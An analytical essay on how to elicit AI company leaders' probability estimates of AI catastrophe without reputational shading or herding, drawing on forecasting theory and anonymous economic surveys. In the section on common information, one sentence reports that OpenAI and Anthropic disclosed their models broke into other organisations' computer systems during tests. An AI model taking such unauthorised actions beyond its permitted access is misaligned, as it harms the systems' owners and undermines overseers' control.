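# How to elicit AI lab leaders' catastrophe estimates without herding

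## What lab leaders say about catastrophe, and how reputation can distort it

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly how likely they think their technology is to cause a disaster. A *catastrophe estimate* is a stated probability that AI causes a defined disaster, such as human extinction or a million deaths, by a given date. A *lab leader* is a chief executive, founder or chief scientist of a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Lab leaders see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not, so their estimates should be informative. But they also hear one another's estimates, and investors, staff and governments judge them by their answers. The estimates they give in public may reflect these pressures as well as their beliefs.

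*Elicitation* means a planned procedure for obtaining a person's probability judgement, unlike a journalist's passing question in an interview. Five kinds of elicitation might reduce herding: anonymous or confidential surveys, sealed estimates submitted simultaneously, scored forecasts, bets for money, and disclosure to regulators. They would help only if something distorts lab leaders' public estimates. The public record gives some reason to take that hypothesis seriously and some reason to doubt it.

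### The public record

Only a few lab leaders have put a number on the chance of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, by June 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had given 10–25%, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had given a figure as high as 20%. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Musk's range at 10–20%. Amodei also told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeated in September 2026.

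Other leaders have described the risk without giving a number. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a reporter on Capitol Hill in July 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low", but would not give a figure or even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later, an interviewer asked him whether there was a 10% chance of extinction. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate and called even a 10% risk by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, said on a 2025 podcast that he was an optimist about doom scenarios, then added that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google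 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said of the odds, "It's not zero", and told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that anything beyond that would be guessing. Ibrahim is not strictly a lab leader, but in 2023 she signed the same public statement on extinction risk as Altman and Amodei.

These answers do not all concern the same event. The field's usual shorthand is *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Reporters also describe the same estimate differently. *Behind the Curtain* treats Amodei's 10–25% as the chance that AI "wipes away our species", while Scribner treats it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". A person could, without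 contradiction, give a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction.

Estimates also cover different periods, when they specify one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20% within three decades, according to Royle. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), has put it above 10% within one decade. The two estimates sound similar but may not agree, because a 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 27% over three (1 − 0.9³), which is above Hinton's whole range.

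### Coxon's claim and Hubinger's reply

Hubinger gave his figure in unusual circumstances. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), resigned from Anthropic with a thread of posts on X. In one post, which bears directly on how far to trust the public record, he wrote that many senior people in the field, both executives and researchers, choose their words for the press so as "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces most of the post, and *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the commentator paddo, supplies its ending. If Coxon is right, these executives are *shading*, which means reporting something other than what they believe because of how others will judge the report.

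This is one former employee's account. Coxon named no executive and did not compare any private figure with a public one. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific incidents, and quoted another AI correspondent, Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about the companies' practices. According to paddo, Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July 2026, after a longer period at OpenAI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, which is decent evidence of his sincerity but has no bearing on whether he judged his bosses correctly.

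Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that the figure is a personal estimate. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, then called the worry common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

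All of this supports Coxon's claim that people inside the labs are afraid. The replies contain almost no evidence for his other claim, that executives tone the fear down for the press, and Hubinger, a senior researcher, gave a blunt number under his own name. Amodei did give the second claim some support. According to paddo's report, he told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On the same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. But an accusation against the whole industry by the head of one competitor doesn't show that any particular leader believes the risk is 20% and says 5%.

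The order in which people spoke also matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the episode a *preference cascade*, in which people who had kept a belief quiet revealed it once they saw others do so. If he is right, the earlier silence was the distortion and the September posts removed it. But the same posts would have appeared if some staff had shifted their opinions towards those of a colleague whose thread was drawing tens of millions of views, so the posts alone cannot show which happened.

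### Agreement with and without herding

*Herding* means moving one's stated estimate closer to other people's than one's own evidence warrants. People engage in *reputational herding* to look competent or to avoid being wrong alone. *Informational herding* comes from giving too much weight to others' statements as evidence. For example, a chief executive might hear three rivals say 15% and treat them as three independent judgements, although the second and third took their figure from the first. She would sincerely believe her new estimate, but would have moved too far towards theirs. A promise of secrecy would not correct her error, but it might change the answer of a reputational herder, who reports a number she does not quite believe.

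The wide spread of estimates counts against simple herding. In Scribner's survey of the field, they range from that of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, to that of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who considers it "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust. Among the heads of the big companies, they range from Altman's "very low" to Amodei's 25%. Part of the spread comes from people estimating different events by different dates, so the real disagreement may be smaller than it looks, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between LeCun and Amodei.

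Among well-known people who give middling numbers, the estimates cluster. Musk says 10–20%, Amodei 10–25%, Hinton 10–20% and Hubinger something above 10%. Herding would produce such a cluster, but so would *common information*, meaning evidence that all respondents share, which makes honest estimates agree. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), for example, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Everyone who estimates the risk saw the same disclosures, so honest estimates should have shifted together. Estimates may also match because people use the same number to express uncertainty. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, and Hinton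 told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Two people who both mean "I have no idea, but it worries me" may independently say 10%.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) notes that empirical researchers sometimes treat a lack of dispersion among professional forecasts as evidence of herding, but that this inference fails when each forecaster's private information is poor. Suppose that public information points to a risk of 10%, one lab leader's private evidence also points to 10%, and another's points to 50%. If both honestly give their private evidence half the weight, they report 10% and 30%. If private evidence deserves only a tenth of the weight, they report 10% and 14%, so their answers are close even though neither has herded.

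The level of agreement among published estimates doesn't show whether lab leaders herd. The theory of strategic forecasting is more useful because it describes when a sensible person would report an estimate that differs from her belief.

### Why a forecaster who wants to look well informed shades her report

Concern for reputation can distort a forecast, even though the honest forecast is the most accurate one and forecasters want to be seen as accurate. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed why in a model they published in 2006 and restated with Iván Marinovic.

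1. Forecaster and audience start from the same public information about some quantity *x*. Its best guess is *m*, and its precision is *v*. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high *v* means that public information pins *x* down tightly.)
2. The forecaster alone sees a private signal *s*, which equals *x* plus random error. Its expected precision is *t*. Neither she nor the audience knows exactly how good her signals are, and she wants the audience to think them good.
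3. Her honest report is the average of the two, weighted by precision: *h* = (*t*·*s* + *v*·*m*)/(*t* + *v*).
4. The audience takes her report *f* to be honest and inverts the formula to recover what she must have seen: *s* = [(*t* + *v*)·*f* − *v*·*m*]/*t*.
5. Later *x* comes out. The audience compares it with the recovered signal, and the smaller the gap, the better informed she looks.

The audience therefore judges her on her signal, *s*, but her own best guess of *x* is *h*, because she knows that the signal contains error and that the truth is probably closer to *m* than *s* is. If the audience works out *s*, she can expect to look wrong by the distance between *s* and *h*. She would rather they think her signal was *h*, and she can lead them to think so by reporting a number closer to *m*.

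If *m* = 10%, *s* = 30% and the precisions are equal, the honest report is 20%. An audience that hears 20% infers a signal of 30%, which is ten points higher than the forecaster expects the truth to be. To seem better informed than she is, she can report 15%, five points below her estimate. The audience then infers a signal of 20%, which is where she expects the truth to lie.

Write *w* for the weight that private evidence deserves, *t*/(*t* + *v*). The honest report is then *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*), and the shaded one is *m* + *w*²(*s* − *m*). With the same *m* and *s*:

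| Weight on private signal (*w*) | Honest report | Shaded report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.9 | 28.0% | 26.2% |

The temptation is greatest in the middle row because a forecaster with hardly any private information has nothing to hide, and one whose private information far outweighs the public information has little use for *m*. Lab leaders plausibly fall between these cases, since they have real inside knowledge of their own models but no private information about how the world will cope with them.

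Nothing in these steps requires the forecaster to hear another forecaster. She moves towards what her audience already believes, which may or may not be what her rivals have said. Coxon's phrase about wanting "to sound sensible" fits this mechanism better than it fits imitation. It also suggests some caution about his contrast between press and private talk. A journalist's starting point may be close to zero and a safety researcher's well above 10%, so an executive who shades towards each listener would sound calm in an interview and frightened in the office canteen, and neither version need be her belief. (That goes a step beyond the model, in which everyone starts from the same *m*.)

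The mechanics come from forecasts of quantities like economic growth, where official statistics eventually show *x*. For a catastrophe estimate, *x* would be the true level of risk, which no official statistic will ever measure. This makes shading worse, because the prospect of a later check ordinarily restrains it, and a check after human extinction would be no use to anyone. Marinovic and colleagues observe that if nobody could ever see the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always report *m* to conceal the noise in their information.

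However, the model assumes that the forecaster does not know how good her own signals are. If she does know, she can advertise good information with a bold report, since only someone with a precise signal should dare to stray far from *m*. Marinovic and colleagues cite 1996 work by Prendergast and Stole in which managers who know their own precision, and whom the market judges only on their actions, give their private signals too much weight. Most founders of AI companies seem confident in their own judgement, so for them the theory could predict exaggeration as easily as caution.

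### What an audience can still believe

Suppose the audience, naive until now, learns about the shading and starts to read 15% as a sign that the forecaster saw 30%. She still expects the truth to be 20% and still wants the audience to infer that she saw 20%, so she now reports 12.5%. Once the audience adjusts to that, she reports 11.25%, and so on down towards 10%. The audience therefore has no fixed rule that will keep translating her exact figure back into her evidence.

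A forecaster's report can still reveal the direction of her evidence. If her signal lies above *m*, she also expects *x* to lie above *m*, so she is happy for the audience to know that her signal was high. The same reasoning applies to a low signal, so neither kind of forecaster gains by pretending to be the other. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the audience reads reports correctly and no forecaster gains by changing hers. The systematic shading is gone because the audience is no longer fooled. But information is still lost, since a report credibly conveys which side of the public figure the private evidence falls on, but not how far from it.

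"Very low", "not zero" and "pretty high" look rather like coarse reports of this kind. But an honest person without a firm number would say the same things, so these phrases are not evidence that reputation is influencing the answers. Changing the rewards for reporting might draw out more exact estimates, but only if leaders hold more exact beliefs than these phrases convey.

### Speaking second

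David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had reached a stronger result in 1990 for people who speak in turn. In their model, two managers make an investment decision one after the other, and each cares only about how clever an outside principal thinks he is. The result depends on the assumption that well-informed people tend to receive the same signal, while the signals of badly informed people vary. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one manager is badly informed. The second manager can avoid that suspicion by copying the first. In equilibrium, as Marinovic and colleagues summarise it, he bases his decision solely on the first manager's choice and ignores his own private information.

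An observer learns nothing from the second manager, whereas in Ottaviani and Sørensen's case the observer at least learns the direction. A similar result can arise without assuming that clever people see things alike, through a mechanism close to the informational herding that Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. In informational herding, early choices accumulate as evidence until a latecomer's own signal no longer changes their decision.

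Leaders give their public catastrophe estimates in sequence, so one who speaks today knows what Musk and Amodei said last year. Hiding earlier answers, as some forecasting experiments do, would keep leaders from following them. It would not stop leaders from shading their estimates towards *m*, because everybody already knows *m*.

### The reward for standing out

Some forecasters want to be known as the one who got it right. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a winner-take-all contest, in which those who come closest to the truth share a prize. A contestant cares about her chance of being right divided by the number of others who make the same correct forecast. Her honest estimate *h* maximises her chance of being right, but that chance is nearly flat around its peak. Moving her forecast slightly from *h*, further from the public figure *m*, barely lowers that chance and leaves fewer rivals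 to share the prize with. She therefore exaggerates in the direction of her private signal.

In the earlier example, with *m* = 10%, *s* = 30% and equal precisions, the formula for a pure contest gives a report of about 22.4%, compared with the honest 20%. Marinovic and colleagues combine the contest and reputation motives in one model. As concern for reputation grows relative to the contest, the report falls from 22.4% to 10%, where it no longer carries any private information. The report is honest, at 20%, only when the two motives exactly offset each other.

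Marinovic and colleagues did not find herding in the data they used to test this. From 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US gross national product, collected by *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004, they estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that an honest forecaster would have used. However, the estimate treats the years as independent, and it would be too high if forecasters started from different views of the economy. Overconfidence would also produce the same result. Studies of stock analysts have mixed results. Two that they cite find that analysts overweight their private information, another finds signs of herding in stock recommendations, and several find more herding among less experienced analysts.

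Reputation, then, doesn't necessarily push lab leaders' estimates closer together. The growth forecasters may also be an imperfect comparison. Anyone could check the forecasts of *Business Week*'s panel each year against the actual figure, which made a contest possible. No one will award a prize for the best estimate of extinction, but a striking estimate may win a lab leader attention now, whether or not it is right. This could push some leaders' estimates up and others' down.

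### A bias that everyone shares

In the models above, the errors cancel on average. Forecasters with high signals shade their reports down and those with low signals shade theirs up (or the reverse, in a contest), so the group is no more optimistic or pessimistic than it should be. Marinovic and colleagues also consider stock analysts, whose employers may profit from optimistic forecasts. If the market rewards all forecasters for leaning the same way, every report shifts in that direction. The shift grows with the size of the reward and the quality of the forecaster's own information, and it shrinks when public information is good. An interest that pushes all respondents' reports the same way is a *shared bias*. It can exist without herding, because each respondent can arrive at it alone.

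Lab leaders have an obvious possible source of shared bias, since their companies all sell AI, but it is unclear which way it pushes their estimates. A low number might calm investors and discourage regulation, and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But the same report notes that sceptics see the industry's warnings as a way to make its products seem all-powerful, which would favour a high number. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how some people saw Hubinger's post as a communications disaster, and others as calculated fear marketing a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. The interests may also differ between companies,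 since a firm that sells itself as the careful one benefits more from a frightening estimate than its rivals do. In that case the biases would partly offset each other and would not strictly be shared.

### What a design can change

Anyone who plans an elicitation can adjust four things, one of which is whether answers are anonymous. If the audience cannot connect an answer with a person, it cannot grade that person, so neither reputation nor the contest gives them a reason to distort the answer. But an anonymous leader might lean further towards what suits the company, since Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fang and Yasuda in which personal reputation helped keep analysts' conflicts of interest in check.

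Estimates that respondents have already seen can also influence their answers. Collecting all the estimates before sharing any prevents later respondents from copying earlier ones out of vanity or misplaced respect. But this can't undo the influence of figures that lab leaders have published since 2025, so the method works best on questions that nobody has yet answered in public.

A designer could also remove the distortion by rewarding accuracy itself, provided that the question has an answer someone will be able to check. In the 2006 model, the distortion arises because the audience rewards people for appearing well informed.

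The last factor is the audience. Investors, colleagues, voters and regulators start with different beliefs and offer different rewards, so the same leader may have reason to understate the risk to one group, overstate it to another, or be frank with a third.

None of the four methods removes a shared bias by itself. A chief executive whose company gains from a low published average still gains from it when the survey is anonymous and the envelopes are sealed. A reward for accuracy doesn't cancel that commercial interest, and leaders have a reason to give low estimates to a regulator who can restrict their product. If five leaders each take five percentage points off their true estimates, the average will be five points too low, even if they answered independently.

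## Anonymous and confidential surveys

If nobody knows which lab leader gave an answer, it can't affect her reputation, so she has no need to understate or exaggerate it. But she also has less reason to take care. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe takes time, and a leader who gains nothing from a good answer may write down the first number that comes to mind, often one she has heard from someone else. An anonymous survey could therefore end reputational herding and still get answers clustered around 10–20% because leaders answered in haste.

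### How much to hide

In an *anonymous survey*, the answers are published without names. Under strict anonymity, the collectors can't link answers to names either, for example because every respondent fills in the same untracked web form. In a *confidential survey*, the collectors know who gave each answer and promise not to reveal it. They can publish the answers with *coded identity*, giving each respondent a number so that outsiders can follow the same unnamed person across surveys.

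Strict anonymity protects respondents best, but the collectors can't check that a chief executive answered in person rather than passing the form to an assistant. If the average rises from 10% to 20% in a year, they also can't tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied. A confidential survey with coded identity solves both problems, but the collector can still see who gave each answer. A lab leader who suspects that the collector will gossip, or that a court will demand the files, has a reason to answer as she would in public. Both methods protect respondents less when the group is small enough for readers to guess who said what, as they try to do with the Federal Reserve's "dot plot" of policymakers' unlabelled interest-rate projections.

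### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The main precedent is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists about the US economy every quarter. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968. More than 50 forecasters took part in each early round, but fewer than 20 did by 1988, and the two organizations stopped running it in 1990. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) recounts how Dean Croushore and a colleague at the Philadelphia Fed revived it later that year and recruited many new forecasters.

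The Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire for its Survey of Professional Forecasters on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's output. According to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, panellists have about ten days to reply, most do so in the last few, and the results appear about three days after the deadline. Besides forecasting growth, inflation and unemployment, panellists estimate the probability that the economy will shrink in the current quarter and in each of the next four. In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters put the chance of a shrinking economy that quarter at 13.3% on average, down from 25.1% three months earlier. Economists have been giving anonymous probabilities of this bad event for more than half a century, although official statistics show within months whether it happened.

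The survey's staff know who the panellists are and publish every individual forecast under a confidential number, which stays the same for all the variables a panellist forecasts. They also thank recent participants by name, except those who prefer not to be listed, without linking anyone to a forecast. The European Central Bank protects its own survey's panel, which averages just under 60 respondents, in much the same way.

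*Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) explains that when a panellist in the American survey changes employer, the code sometimes moves with the person and sometimes stays with the firm, depending on whose forecast it seems to be. The same question would come up with lab leaders, since a chief executive can answer for herself or for her company, and the two answers may differ. The collector would have to specify which answer to give.

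In *Introducing*, Croushore (1993) set out the case for anonymity. An economist who knows that nobody will see her name can report what she believes about interest rates, even if it contradicts her firm's official position. She is also more likely to report an extreme view that she holds, such as 5% growth in the coming year, because she feels no pressure to conform to the consensus. Croushore also noted that some economists believed anonymity would make forecasts less accurate, because anonymous forecasters can't claim credit for good forecasts and don't have to answer for bad ones.

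That objection matters more when there are fewer respondents, and there are not many lab leaders. As an invented example, suppose that leaders who answer under their own names report 5 percentage points too low on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. Anonymity removes the bias but makes them careless, which raises the standard deviation to 15 points. The expected squared error of the group's average is the square of the bias plus the variance divided by the number of people. With five respondents, that is 30 for the named survey and 45 for the anonymous one, so the named survey is more accurate. With eight respondents the two tie at about 28, and with 50 the anonymous survey is far better, at 4.5 against 25.5. In general, adding respondents reduces the error from carelessness but not from a shared bias.

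### Whether anonymity changes the forecasts

In 1993, the hope was that anonymity would free people to take extreme positions. By 2019, anonymity was being defended for the opposite reason. Croushore and Stark cite research suggesting that some forecasters make extreme forecasts to get publicity when surveys publish their names, and they present anonymity as a way to remove that motive. Both effects could be real, since some forecasters may want to blend in and others to stand out. Removing names should widen the spread of answers if named forecasters mostly herd, and narrow it if they mostly seek publicity.

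Marinovic and colleagues made a rough comparison and found more dispersion in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in one that names its forecasters. This appears to favour the 1993 argument, but they took it as a hint that forecasters might be exaggerating even more in the anonymous survey, and said this needed closer study. The surveys also have different panels, which alone may explain the gap.

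Their theory doesn't predict what forecasters do when no reward depends on their report. Anonymity removes a reason to distort without adding a reason to be honest, so a forecaster who doesn't care either way will probably do whatever is easiest. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Changing those numbers would be a nuisance, and some forecasters may also fear that the survey's editor, who knows their names, would compare the two sets and catch them telling the public something they don't believe.

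This habit makes the survey a weaker test of candour, but it may also explain why anonymity hasn't made the forecasts sloppy. The panellists are professional forecasters whose clients and employers see their published numbers, so they have already prepared those numbers carefully. No lab leader has a catastrophe estimate carefully prepared for clients. Some have given journalists a figure, though, and they might repeat it in an anonymous survey.

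An older test suggests that forecasters behave differently in named and anonymous surveys. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995), Owen Lamont studied the named forecasters in *Business Week*'s survey. He found that as they became older and more established, their forecasts grew more radical and, on the whole, less accurate, which he attributed to reputation. Tom Stark ran the test on the anonymous Philadelphia survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He argued that a difference in method between the surveys could explain both findings. Anonymity is the obvious candidate, since established forecasters gain nothing from a daring forecast that nobody can trace to them. If every panellist were reusing published numbers, Lamont's pattern should have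 appeared in the anonymous survey too. So either some forecasters change their numbers when their names are hidden, or the two panels contained different sorts of people.

### Why herding is hard to detect

Statistical tests for herding check, roughly, whether a forecaster would have been more accurate if she had given the consensus more weight or less. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that these tests can indicate strategic behaviour where there is none. He counts a forecaster as herding if she puts undue weight on other people's views, whether that moves her towards the consensus or away from it.

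False alarms can come from *noise*, by which Clements means any difference between forecasts that doesn't reflect useful private information. An honest forecast is *f* = *e* + *n*, where *e* is the best estimate from the forecaster's evidence and *n* is noise, perhaps from a quirk in her model. The covariance between the error, *x* − *f*, and the forecast is then minus the variance of *n*, so when her forecast is unusually high it tends to be too high. If everyone's evidence points to 2% growth but one economist's model leads her to say 3%, she will be a percentage point too high on average. An analyst might conclude that she is deliberately differing from other forecasters, even though she has never looked at their forecasts.

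Stale information causes a different false alarm. If some forecasters haven't updated their numbers recently, the previous consensus reflects news that they haven't taken into account, and their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had moved towards it. They appear to be mishandling the consensus when their numbers are only out of date.

Clements ran the tests on the Philadelphia survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation between 1981 and 2013, and weighed the results against these alternatives. He found little evidence that forecasters were strategically moving towards or away from the consensus. Lab leaders' catastrophe estimates probably contain far more noise than growth forecasts. No test of this kind could distinguish someone who says 10% because it is a round number that conveys worry from someone who says 10% because Amodei did.

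Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, reached a different conclusion from the same survey. They reasoned that a forecaster who wants to stand out will give too little weight to information that everyone has and too much to her own. One who wants to blend in will do the opposite, and one who simply overreacts to news will give both kinds too much weight. Their main measure of public information was the average forecast from the previous round. Panellists gave it too little weight and overreacted to the rest of their information. They also underused the latest official data, but less so. This fits a wish to stand out, because the previous average tells a forecaster what her rivals think as well as how the economy is likely to change.

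For comparison, Gemmi and Valchev applied the test to forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for internal use and release only five years later. They found neither overreaction nor underreaction. This supports their interpretation, although a large staff may avoid biases that individual forecasters have, whatever their motives. Stale information doesn't explain the main result well, since it would account for the neglect of public news but not the overreaction to private news.

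Gemmi and Valchev argue, and present evidence, that panellists give the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey the same forecasts as they give to named surveys. The incentive to show off in the named surveys therefore also affects the anonymous one. A survey of lab leaders would face the same problem if it asked for the *p(doom)* that they have been quoting for years. It would have a better chance of avoiding this with a question that they have never answered in public, such as the probability that their own company's next model causes a million deaths.

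Neither study found that the forecasters herd. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the panellists' true beliefs differ by 20–80% less than their reports do. If lab leaders behaved the same way, effective anonymity would bring their answers closer together, and an observer who took agreement as a sign of herding would wrongly conclude that the anonymity had failed.

### The average of honest answers

Even if every lab leader answers candidly, the average of their estimates gives too much weight to public information, because each leader has counted it separately. Suppose that public information points to a 10% risk and that five leaders each have private evidence pointing to 30%. If private and public evidence are equally precise, each leader reports 20%, so the average is 20%. But someone who could see all the evidence would count the public information only once and estimate (10 + 5 × 30)/6,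 or about 27%. Marinovic and colleagues show that averages of honest forecasts have this bias in general.

Exaggeration partly corrects this. When panellists lean too heavily on their own information, each forecast gets worse, but their private errors largely cancel in the average. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that this makes the survey's average 30–100% more precise than an average of the panellists' true beliefs would be. Honest answers may therefore matter less to a collector who wants only the average than to one who wants to know what each leader thinks.

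The correction in the example assumes that the five leaders' evidence is independent, but much of it is shared because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five had the same private evidence, the right answer would be 20%. A collector would have to ask the leaders for their reasons as well as their numbers to choose between 20% and 27%, but detailed reasons make it easier to identify who gave them.

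### Following the crowd in private

Anonymity does nothing about informational herding. Forecasters can be drawn strongly toward the average even when their reputations are not at stake, as a German survey of stock market forecasters shows. Its organisers publish only the average forecast. *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, by Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf, uses answers from 453 forecasters between 1991 and 2008, who said whether they expected share prices to rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. When the previous average for the US market was two standard deviations higher, a forecaster was about 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise. This is a large effect, since forecasters predicted a rise only about 39% of the time overall.

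The average had more influence on young forecasters and on portfolio managers, whom earlier studies had found especially likely to herd. Rangvid and colleagues argue that reputation can't explain this, since no outsider could check an individual's record. They think forecasters were guessing what other investors would do, because share prices depend on what investors expect. They also rule out informational herding because nobody could see individual forecasts. That reason seems insufficient, since everyone could see the average, and a forecaster can give too much weight to an average as easily as to a colleague's opinion.

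Other people's beliefs affect the chance of an AI catastrophe less directly than they affect a share price, but they still matter, since a lab whose rivals think the risk is small may expect them to cut corners. Lab leaders already have plenty of other people's estimates to lean on. An anonymous survey that publishes its average each year would add another, and could itself cause some informational herding.

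### Stock analysts who became anonymous

The most direct evidence that anonymity changes forecasts comes from stock analysts, who work for brokerage houses and predict companies' earnings. Their forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because a brokerage may want business from the companies its analysts cover. The data firm Thomson Reuters made some of its analyst research anonymous, while other analysts remained named. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* used this change as a natural experiment and found that, after the switch, the anonymous analysts' forecasts were less optimistic and more accurate than those of the named analysts.

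The effects were stronger among analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as one would expect if anonymity was the cause. Many analysts could be identified. *good bye ibes*, a web page demonstrating a method that Law published in 2023, reports that the method has an average success rate of about 56% at recovering the identities behind anonymised forecasts. The effects were also stronger where the brokerage had no existing investment banking relationship with the company. Lin concludes that anonymity relieved analysts of pressure from their employers to please clients. Analysts were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the result depends on the groups being otherwise similar.

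The analysts in this experiment became more accurate when they were anonymous, whereas the economists whom Croushore mentioned would have expected them to become less accurate. The result is also evidence against the worry, raised by Fang and Yasuda's work, that anonymous forecasters would lean further towards their employers' interests. But the change hid the analysts' names only from the public. An analyst's employer still knows who wrote each forecast and can penalise careless work, which would not be possible under strict anonymity.

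Anonymity may also do less to reduce bias in lab leaders' estimates than in analysts' forecasts. An analyst's optimism favours a particular company, which can't reward someone it can't identify. But a lab leader's company may gain from a low published average no matter who lowered it. Her influence on that average is limited, though. If she is one of five respondents and takes ten points off her estimate, the mean falls by two points and the median may not move. That effect may be too small to make lying worthwhile, unless she expects the other four to lower their estimates too.

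### What anonymous AI researchers have said

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading people working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event on the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The organisers published the results and a selection of comments without names.

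These estimates are higher and more varied than the ones lab leaders give in public, but the difference can't be attributed to anonymity, because the respondents and the question also differed. The respondents were leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on it. The question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. The answers weren't independent, even though they were anonymous, because some attendees had read the summit's agenda and one another's memos before they replied.

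Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, drew on a sample closer to the companies. They invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 (about one in seven) accepted. Seven were research scientists at frontier AI companies and four were former ones. Nine worked or studied at universities, and the others came from industry and non-profit organisations. Ten of the 25 joined through professional contacts or on the recommendation of earlier participants, so part of the sample came from one network.

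The interviewers knew whom they were talking to, so the study was confidential rather than anonymous. They replaced names with numbers, described employers only by type, deleted recordings after transcription unless a participant asked otherwise, and let participants review their quotations. Even so, two quotations from one doctoral student appear in the appendix with the name of the student's university.

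Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about the automation of AI research but didn't collect catastrophe estimates. Twenty of them called such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews also suggest what people in the field think is safe to say. A participant at a university said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though people in Silicon Valley discussed it freely. A lab researcher said that staff could talk about such things at work with their leaders' encouragement, while academics feared for their funding. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

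If these accounts are right, the respectable answer depends on the workplace. Professors who adjust their estimates to seem respectable would lower them, while lab researchers might raise theirs. Anonymity should then raise professors' estimates and lower lab researchers', and a survey that reported only the overall average could miss both shifts. The interviews can't show whether this happens, since nobody asked a comparable group to answer the same questions under their own names.

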